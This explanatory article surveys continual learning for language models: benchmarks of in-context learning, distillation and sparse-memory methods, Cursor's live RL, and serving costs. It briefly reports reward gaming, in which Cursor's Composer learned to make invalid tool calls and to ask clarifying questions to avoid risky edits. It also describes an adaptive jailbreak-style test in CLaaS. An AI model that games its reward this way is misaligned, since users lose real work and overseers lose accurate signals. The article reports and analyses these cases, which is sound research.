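| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
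| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

These figures are from the paper, and they differ slightly from those on the live leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. In a copy of the leaderboard from 25 November, the top gain is 24.1%, which Sonnet 4.6 reaches both with plain context and in Claude Code.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. It takes the first two places for total reward, but its advantage is less clear when the systems use the same model. Mem0 matched plain context on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the margins of error overlap. The table shows no reliable benefit from adding a memory system, and doing so was sometimes expensive. ACE cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the same model with plain context. *SCLATE*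 (2026), a comparison from September, similarly found that an added memory system did not reliably beat the one already in the harness, and that no harness or memory was best for every model.

Experience could even make a system worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Yet the same model with the same notepad had the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting. A notepad helps when the regularities are stable and the model has identified them correctly, but if the model writes down a wrong lesson about an opponent, that lesson carries over into every later hand.

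The figure of one quarter is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a person would score. The paper has no human baseline, and Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, was still working on one for selected tasks in November. Also, no learner could get a perfect score, which would require answering every question in the database task without any exploratory queries and fixing every bug in the programming task in one step.

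The results are also getting old. In November the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with no entries for Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, Anthropic's Fable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. The sequences are short, at 12 to 120 problems. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) acknowledged that it may not have pushed in-context learning far enough to expose its limits. Plain context has an advantage as long as most of the history fits in the window, because nothing gets lost in a summary.

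### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested a longer kind of practice, and its results changed quickly. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. One playthrough of the tested section offers up to 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. An agent gets the rules, a card database and a map, plays many times, and may keep notes. Only the last playthroughs count toward its score, so it can experiment in the earlier ones.

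Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one expert had reached. Newer models did better than older ones from the start but improved no more with practice. They also kept making the basic mistake of taking too much fatigue, the game's term for harm that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds, and random play took 3.5.

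To find out whether poor notes were the whole problem, Epoch gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The models apparently had trouble applying good advice as well as working it out for themselves. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and specific steps to follow, which had a larger effect. The small gain from the first guide may therefore have had as much to do with how it presented its advice as with the models.

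The expert baseline was one player's recollection of a recent game, so Epoch recruited 15 people for a proper comparison between mid-July and mid-August. Their gaming experience varied, and they played through a text interface similar to the agents', earning $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Epoch also offered a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI", and a larger bonus for reaching 15. Thirteen people stayed in the study, and the best score was 21 out of 21.

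Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's main page, describes different measures of learning for models and people. A model's learning is its score in a longer run minus its score in a run of only two playthroughs, where each score is the better of the run's last two playthroughs. A person can't start again as a beginner, so Epoch compares the person's first two playthroughs with their last two. Participants knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may make their learning look larger than it was, although Epoch saw no one treat those games as throwaways.

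At the end of July, Generality Labs, which Epoch had hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game but questioned what it revealed about continual learning. The auditors thought the test "may measure continual learning" but also held the models back. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and compaction could interrupt the agents mid-game without warning. The auditors recommended regular sessions for reorganising notes, warnings before compaction, and many more playthroughs.

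Epoch accepted these points but declined most of the changes. In its October reply, it argued that keeping notes in order and coping with compaction are part of what a long task requires. It had tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to measure how models perform off the shelf, but a low score under these conditions is weak evidence of what the same weights could do in a better harness.

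Epoch's own experiments show how much such settings matter. In August it compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at around 90% of each model's full window, which keeps more raw history. With the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September were far better than any before them. It reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's authors. It did so by exploiting a single card that let it avoid most of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had played the card without discovering what it could do. Epoch banned the card on 22 September to test whether models could learn the game as a whole, and reran several other models to check that the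 ban hardly affected their scores. But the best human player had used the same trick, so the ban may have removed a real discovery made through play.

By October, practice itself had begun to help. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after only two, and other frontier models gained between two and three. At the time of the audit in July, the equivalent figures had been negative or indistinguishable from zero. In a later analysis of newer models, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives, unless the October gain depended on the setting, but both findings show that the best models now improve with practice.

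Like the July models, these models have fixed weights during play. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch also revised its instructions and scoring over the summer. But the method of playing, taking notes and playing again stayed the same, and newer models benefited more from it. This is what one would expect if the problem were one of scaling or data. In July, Epoch thought it plausible that focused training would improve play, and suspected that AI companies hadn't made this a priority.

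### The same weights in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter period. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out earlier in 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*), although people could solve every game.

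ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes, and only those notes carry forward. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. The scores at each level of reasoning effort (how much the model works through before acting) were:

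| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the standard harness to the one with OpenAI's features raised the score by about 36 points. The best result with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard result. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it was 3.66 times faster with OpenAI's features and used 49% fewer tokens.

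In the standard harness, the model has to reconstruct its understanding of a game from its own notes, and it loses whatever it left out of them. More reasoning usually helps with this, which would explain why effort makes such a difference there and so little in the other column. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score was 96.7%. Keeping the earlier conversation available may therefore explain much of the improvement. ARC Prize preserved both the hidden reasoning and the earlier conversation in the same test, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

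The weights were the same in both columns, so the missing 36 points at maximum effort can't be due to anything the weights lack. That part of the failure was a design problem, and changing the harness fixed it. Other models can benefit too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

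The model matters a lot too. OpenAI's launch announcement compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, with notes as the only way to retain what was learned. Astra's notes were unusually dense. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand, close to algebra, for object positions, the effects of the controls and the order of the next moves.

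Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed a level. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from models even after models began to solve the games. The games are small worlds with fixed rules, though, and ARC Prize stresses that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A model can master a game in one sitting and still be unable to build, over many weeks, on what it learned.

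### Where the learning breaks down

A common failing among agents that don't improve is that they explore too little. In *Earthborne Rangers* the choice of deck matters more than any other decision, since the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Epoch roughly counted 32 types of deck. An agent with most of its playthroughs free for practice should try many of them, but the models in the July report used their favourite type in between half and all of their practice games. Some newer models explored less than older ones. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through several practice games to reach the ones that counted. An agent that repeats one strategy collects very little evidence about the others, so better notes wouldn't help it much.

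Agents also misjudge how much new evidence should change their minds. Asawa and colleagues often saw them stick to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the survival task, one agent on its fifteenth study had material from earlier studies that was relevant to the groups it had to assess. It dismissed 28 of the 36 groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave those 28 the same estimate, which earned almost nothing. Asawa says in the talk that the schema did apply, so the agent failed to recognise that it already had the information it needed.

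An agent forecasting sales made the opposite mistake and overreacted to its latest result. After its forecasts scored 0.945, it concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a certain bed frame in New York, and made its next forecast for that product almost flat. When the score fell to 0.936, it decided that it had predicted too few, and submitted a forecast that grew by about 16% a year. Each score was a single number for 75 forecasts, so it couldn't show which product's forecast was wrong or in which direction. The agent drew conclusions about the bed frame anyway, and then forgot the lesson it had drawn the time before. Sticking to an old belief and overreacting to the latest result both come from weighing old and new evidence badly, and a larger memory doesn't fix that.

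Notes are the third weak point. SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* reports how well agents write "skills", which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Agents solved 10.2% of the tasks without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. With the best skills that a model wrote for itself, they solved 38.8%, which closed about 45% of the gap. So in these tasks a frozen model could use good instructions, and the main obstacle was writing them. The models' skills worked about as well on new cases as on the case they came from, which means that they fell short because they missed part of how the task worked, not because they simply memorised an example.

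Letting a model revise its skills repeatedly did not solve this. In one set of tasks, Sonnet 4.6 got slightly better after reviewing its own attempts, then much worse. In the same tasks, it improved steadily with guidance from a teacher who had seen the human-written skills. SkillLearnBench cites this as evidence that outside feedback brings real gains, but averaged over six models and 20 tasks, agents with a teacher solved 27.5%, fewer than the 31.1% they solved by correcting themselves or the 30.4% with their first draft. Feedback seems to help only if the model can turn it into better instructions, which some of these models could not do.

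*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on work closer to a job. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of the assignments. These scores reflect ability as well as learning, because an agent that can't do the first assignment never reaches the others. Giving systems detailed feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of assignments they passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Part of that small gain may come from having a second attempt.

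Frozen models are clearly getting better at learning within a short run, and neither *Earthborne Rangers* nor ARC-AGI-3 has shown a limit that better models or harnesses could not raise. This may not hold for much longer runs. Ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a working week at most, and Epoch has stopped testing longer runs. The new employee in Legg's example would keep learning for months, and by then an agent that relied on notes would have far more of them to search, check and update before starting work each day.

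## Moving experience into the weights

Consolidation would spare an agent most of that daily reading by training what the model has learned in context, or stored in notes, into its weights. This involves collecting experience, deciding what was worth learning, turning that into training examples or a reward, updating some or all of the weights, and then checking what else changed.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a loop around two text games. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target. The model isn't given the rules, only a description of what each move did, such as hitting a wall. After 15 to 50 games, it goes through the records one by one and writes down lessons that should apply to other games. Training then builds the lessons into the weights,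 the new version plays more games, and the cycle repeats. Nobody scores the games or labels the right moves.

### Context distillation

The training step uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has some extra context c, which here is the list of lessons. The student sees only the situation x. The student writes a response y, and at every token the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to what comes next:

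$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,c,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here |y| is the length of the response and y_{<t} is the part of it before token t. The teacher's weights stay frozen while the student's change.

One lesson from the database task is that electronics prices are in cents. If the model divides the price by 100 with probability 90% when it has this note and 10% when it doesn't, the divergence at that point would be 1.76. It would fall to zero once the student reached 90% without the note. Where the note makes no difference to the next token, the divergence is zero from the start, so there is nothing to learn.

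The idea is several years old. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers gave a 52-billion-weight model a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, saved its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, and trained models of several sizes to match them without the prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a teacher model works through a problem on a scratchpad, and a student model learns to give the final answer directly.

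*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls the method off-policy if the teacher writes the response y and on-policy if the student does. A student that trains only on the teacher's responses gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy training corrects those mistakes where they occur and, like reinforcement learning, tends to cause less forgetting, but it requires generating new attempts. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) points out that the ideal loss would require the teacher to attempt the whole task again. Dong and colleagues avoid this by cutting off recorded games partway through and having the student write only the next response, so the training program never needs access to the user's environment.

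They tried the loop on Qwen3 models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. Adding lessons to the context helped at first, then stopped helping as the window filled up. After consolidation, the models did better without the lessons in context than they had with them, and they improved again in later rounds. By the third round, the smallest model's responses in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. On-policy training also preserved the models' ability to follow instructions better than off-policy training did. But each game lasted at most five turns, and the models received explicit feedback on the effect of every move, which few jobs provide.

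### A model as its own teacher

A worked example can replace the lessons. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. The method depends on the model being good at in-context learning. On a test of choosing the right call to a software tool, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time by itself and every time with a demonstration. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Shenfeld's earlier work on reinforcement learning suggests that training toward this closer target should cause less forgetting.

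The researchers trained the 7-billion-weight model on only three tasks, one after another: tool use, chemistry and medical questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded as soon as training on the next began, while self-distillation kept all three. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, and the model still lost some earlier abilities. The student also picked up odd habits from the teacher. A teacher given an article may begin an answer with "Based on the text...", and the student sometimes did the same when it had no text.

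Six months later, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results from a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher sees feedback on the model's attempts. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% in the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score started at 48.9% and finished at 9.9%. A version in which the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step collapsed after the third stage. A model trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares several complete answers and reinforces the better ones, made smaller gains in mathematics and science but finished above the starting model in every category.

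Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the feature that makes self-distillation efficient, which is that every token is a target. Training therefore reinforces stray phrases and wrong steps in the teacher's output along with the useful parts. If the teacher is then updated along with the student, the errors feed back into the next round of targets. Learning from its own answers therefore doesn't protect a model if the teacher is unreliable. Keeping the teacher fixed for ten steps at a time repaired much of the damage when the model trained only on mathematics, raising the average over five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%. Shenfeld and colleagues' model may have held up better because its teachers had correct demonstrations to work from.

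The best method also depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) separates new domains from facts that drift over time, and compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B. On a series of unrelated domains (tool use, finance and biology), a form of self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three. The researchers then used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether a model could learn facts that had changed without losing the others. Here the same self-distillation method lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. GRPO did best here among the methods that update all the weights.

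In a third test, the models predicted from a company's annual filing whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. The evidence in any one filing is weak, so many of the rewards are due to luck. GRPO got worse under these conditions, while self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. The study provides only limited evidence about Shenfeld and colleagues' method, because its version of self-distillation uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, without a demonstration. This design pulls the student back toward old beliefs, which is useful when the evidence is noisy but harmful when an old belief has become false.

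### Study material

New facts are a harder test than new skills, because the model has nothing to build on. Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after their model's training data ended, and compared several ways of teaching the model the information in them. They used indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, to test whether the model could use a fact, not just repeat it.

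| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article placed in the context | 91% | 100% |

The model learned very little from training on the articles themselves, probably because next-token training on a single wording mostly teaches that wording. Many methods therefore have a model write its own training material, such as paraphrases or questions and answers. In *RoDeL* (2026), one model writes questions about a document, a teacher model answers them with access to the document, and a student model learns to give the same answers without it.

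Study material can also connect new problems to what the model already does. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, add a general procedure to each training problem. A problem about solving for u, for example, comes with the instruction to rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve and check. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on four mathematical subjects in turn. The added procedures reduced forgetting, measured as the average drop from each subject's best score, from 42.4 points to 7.1. But the model made no net gain, as its average score over the four subjects was 26.3% before any training and 25.1% afterwards. A Llama model of the same size improved from 8.7% to 22.8%, but it forgot little even without the procedures.

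### Adapters and sparse memory

Developers can also leave the old weights unchanged and store new material in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model, often as a low-rank update such as LoRA. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) trains one adapter per document to match the predictions and internal activations of a teacher model that has the document in its context. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

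Separate adapters bring back some of the difficulties of separate notes, though. The system has to choose which one to attach, and a question may need facts from two adapters that were trained separately. In the July comparison, a method called Cartridges trained a small component for each stage on top of a frozen model. It was among the best at preserving unchanged facts, but its average score on changed facts was slightly below the untrained model's.

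Sparse memory layers put the storage inside the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, much as in attention, but both are trainable weights. For each token, each of four memory heads finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and mixes their values.

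Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore score each slot i by how specific it is to the new text:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, |B| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n_i is how many of those batches use the slot. Lin and colleagues sampled 1,000 batches. The logarithm is zero for a slot used in all of them, so the program never selects that slot over a more specific one. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

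They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on questions it could already answer before the training. Its score on these questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse memory, even though it learned at least as many of the new facts that way. Part of the benefit came from using plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a version of Adam. This fits with Han and colleagues' finding that Adam's scaling of small gradients causes some forgetting, although full fine-tuning and LoRA did not benefit from the same switch.

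Lin and colleagues' model was pretrained with a memory table, which existing frontier models would lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and also reports little forgetting. Both studies concentrate on factual questions. A fact may fit in a few hundred memory slots, but it is less clear that a skill such as diagnosing a software fault would, because it draws on much more of the network.

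### Weights that change as the model reads

Test-time training updates weights while the model is processing an input. There are no answers to learn from at that point, so the model trains on a task that the input itself provides, such as predicting the next piece of text:

$$W_{t} = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1};\,x_t)$$

Here x_t is the latest piece of text, ℓ is the loss on it, and W is the small part of the network that is updated. W works as a compressed memory of the text so far. Unlike the keys and values of attention, it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

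Whether this amounts to continual learning depends on whether the changes to W persist, which Hou and colleagues identify as the key distinction. They note that much of the computation models do at the time of use leaves the system unchanged once it has answered. The July comparison included In-place TTT, a version that resets the weights after every input. Its accuracy on the company filings averaged 46.9%, about chance level, with no trend from year to year. That result is weak evidence about test-time training that keeps its updates, which would face the ordinary problem of forgetting.

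Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google went further in *Nested Learning* (2025), which treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their design includes a chain of blocks, where block k changes only once every C_k tokens:

$$W^{(k)}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} W^{(k)}_t - \eta_k \displaystyle\sum_{i=t-C_k+1}^{t} \nabla \ell_i & \text{if } C_k \text{ divides } t \\ W^{(k)}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

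A fast block might change every few dozen tokens and a slow one every million. This is an attempt to supply the "something in the middle" that Legg said was missing. Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle and reported that, at sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, it predicted text better than standard transformers of similar size.

A slow block adds up the gradients from a long stretch of text, so a detail that appears only once has little effect on it. This protects old knowledge, but it could also lose something that a person would remember for years after hearing it once. Blocks with different speeds provide several places to store information, but the speeds don't determine which information should move from a fast block to a slow one.

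### Learning from live use

At least one company already trains deployed models on what their users do. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple case. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

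$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in each cycle Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs tests to catch anything that got worse. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% sooner.

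These gains are small, but they come from a real product and show that a deployed model can be updated frequently, so no fundamental barrier prevents all further training. However, Legg's new employee learns in a different way. Cursor trains one shared model on the behaviour of a very large number of users, and the model gets slightly better at what most of them want. This doesn't teach it how a particular company organises its code, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

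*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a system designed to learn from much less data. The system sits behind an ordinary chat interface and stores each conversation with its reward in a replay buffer. Once the buffer holds enough examples, a second process samples from it at random, updates a LoRA adapter and loads the new adapter into the running model. Each conversation can stay in the buffer for a set number of updates, and a longer stay extracts more from scarce data. With one of the training methods, however, results improved only up to 25 updates and then became unstable, because the model had changed too much since it produced the conversations.

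In June the researchers tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios, in five blocks of 20. In each one, another model tried to talk Qwen into breaking the rules in its instructions, and adapted its attacks as Qwen improved. These were the results, averaged over nine runs:

| Method | Defences that succeeded, at the end | Success on blocks not yet seen | Drop on earlier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
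| Earlier examples in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

SDPO was the best method here but did poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments, probably because the tasks differed. Fallah and colleagues' scenarios all exercise the same skill, so an update that helps with one tends to help with the rest, while Wang and colleagues moved between four domains. CLaaS also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so it is unclear whether the adapter made the model worse at anything else. The in-context system was also a weak baseline, since it finished below the model that had learned nothing.

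### Where the learning signal comes from

CLaaS used a program to check whether the model had kept to its rules. Most work has no such program, and the available substitutes are crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source copy of the Tab approach that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even though the user may have been reading it or answering the phone.

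This kind of noise averages out over many suggestions, but a single user can't supply enough of them. Suppose a change in the model's behaviour would raise acceptance from 50% to 52%. A standard statistical test needs about 10,000 suggestions with the change and 10,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. If one in a hundred of them produced a suggestion, the company would collect 20,000 suggestions in about seven minutes. A programmer who saw 100 suggestions a day would need 200 days, by which time the project may have changed.

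Longer tasks make this worse, because one result has to account for many actions. In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in proportion to

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where a_t is the action taken in situation s_t and R is the reward for the whole task. The same R multiplies every term. If an agent takes 100 steps, makes a mistake at step 12 and repairs it by luck at step 80, success reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Only over many attempts do the useful actions stand out. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between replies. They think such feedback will be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

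A reward can also teach the wrong thing. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Since those examples never earned a negative reward, training pushed Composer toward making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Another version of the reward penalised bad edits but not questions, so Composer began asking for clarification to avoid risky edits. Cursor could notice and correct both problems because its engineers were watching data from many users. An agent learning from one person would have nobody to notice that it had started asking questions to avoid work.

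Distillation avoids part of this difficulty. A written comment such as "the totals are wrong because you counted refunds twice" gives the teacher information it can use at every token, whereas a numerical reward would only give the whole answer a low score. But someone or something has to turn the experience into a correct lesson, and frozen agents often do that badly. The agent that blamed a bed frame for a change in its overall score would have produced a confident teacher and false training data. Once training has spread a false lesson across the weights, removing it takes more training, which is harder than deleting a note.

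*Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) adds two safeguards. The system checks each lesson by replaying past sessions before using it, and it never distils a lesson on the session it came from, because the model might copy details of that session instead of the general point. Replay helps when past cases resemble future ones and the system can tell whether a replay went well. There may be nothing to replay for a decision whose consequences appear a year later, such as how to design a database.

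### Larger models and longer sequences

Most of the controlled experiments used models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Self-distillation may work better in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions, and it scored lower at 3 billion weights, four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. Larger models make better teachers because they are better at in-context learning. But this comparison covers only one task and three model sizes. A frontier model also has many more abilities that an update could damage, and a short list of tests could miss the damage.

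Cursor's work provides some evidence from larger systems. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. However, the published gains from live training are for the earlier Composer 1.5, and they cover how users responded, not which older abilities the model kept.

The sequences in these studies are also short compared with a career, or even a year in a job:

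| Study | Model | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 3 skills |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion | 4 domains |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | 8 billion | 3 domains, 3 sets of changed facts, 6 years of filings |
| Fallah and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 scenarios of one kind |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 single facts, or 1,824 passages |

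*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a longer test outside language models. The models predicted maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and the company couldn't keep all the old sensor data. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. However, each new configuration was a variation on the same prediction task, which is much easier than learning a programming language one month and tax law the next.

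None of these studies trains a language model through hundreds of rounds of varied work and then measures what it still knows and how well it can still learn. A model on Composer's five-hour cycle would go through about 1,750 updates in a year, close to the 2,000 tasks over which Dohare and colleagues' network lost much of its ability to learn. Cursor's experience suggests that many small updates to one product can work, but Cursor has not published a test of what its model retains and how well it can still learn after those updates. The experiments so far suggest a design problem with several partial solutions, but none has been shown to last through a year of varied work.

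## Why developers keep deployed models fixed

Cursor already retrains a deployed model every few hours, so unsolved research problems can't be the only reason most developers leave a model's weights alone between releases. Fixed weights are cheaper to serve because all users can share them. They also let a developer test a model once and rely on the results afterwards. Both advantages would remain even if researchers completely solved forgetting.

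### The cost of personal weights

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and multiply by them, and the reading is slow. Servers therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves everyone. On the podcast episode *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, showed Patel how to estimate the right size for a batch. For B users, the times for multiplying and reading are roughly

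$$t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{B\,N_{\text{active}}}{C}, \qquad t_{\text{memory}} = \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{M}$$

Here C is the number of multiplications the chip can do per second and M is the number of weights it can read per second. N_total counts all the weights and N_active only those that a single token uses, since many large models use a fraction of their weights at a time. In a small batch, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. The two times are equal when

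$$B = \frac{C}{M}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}} \approx 300 \times 8 = 2{,}400$$

The 300 is typical of current chips. The 8 is Pope's figure for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, based on the share of its specialised blocks he assumes are active. He also says 37 billion of its 700 billion weights are active, which would put the batch nearer 5,700. Either way, a server must run thousands of conversations on the same weights at once to be efficient.

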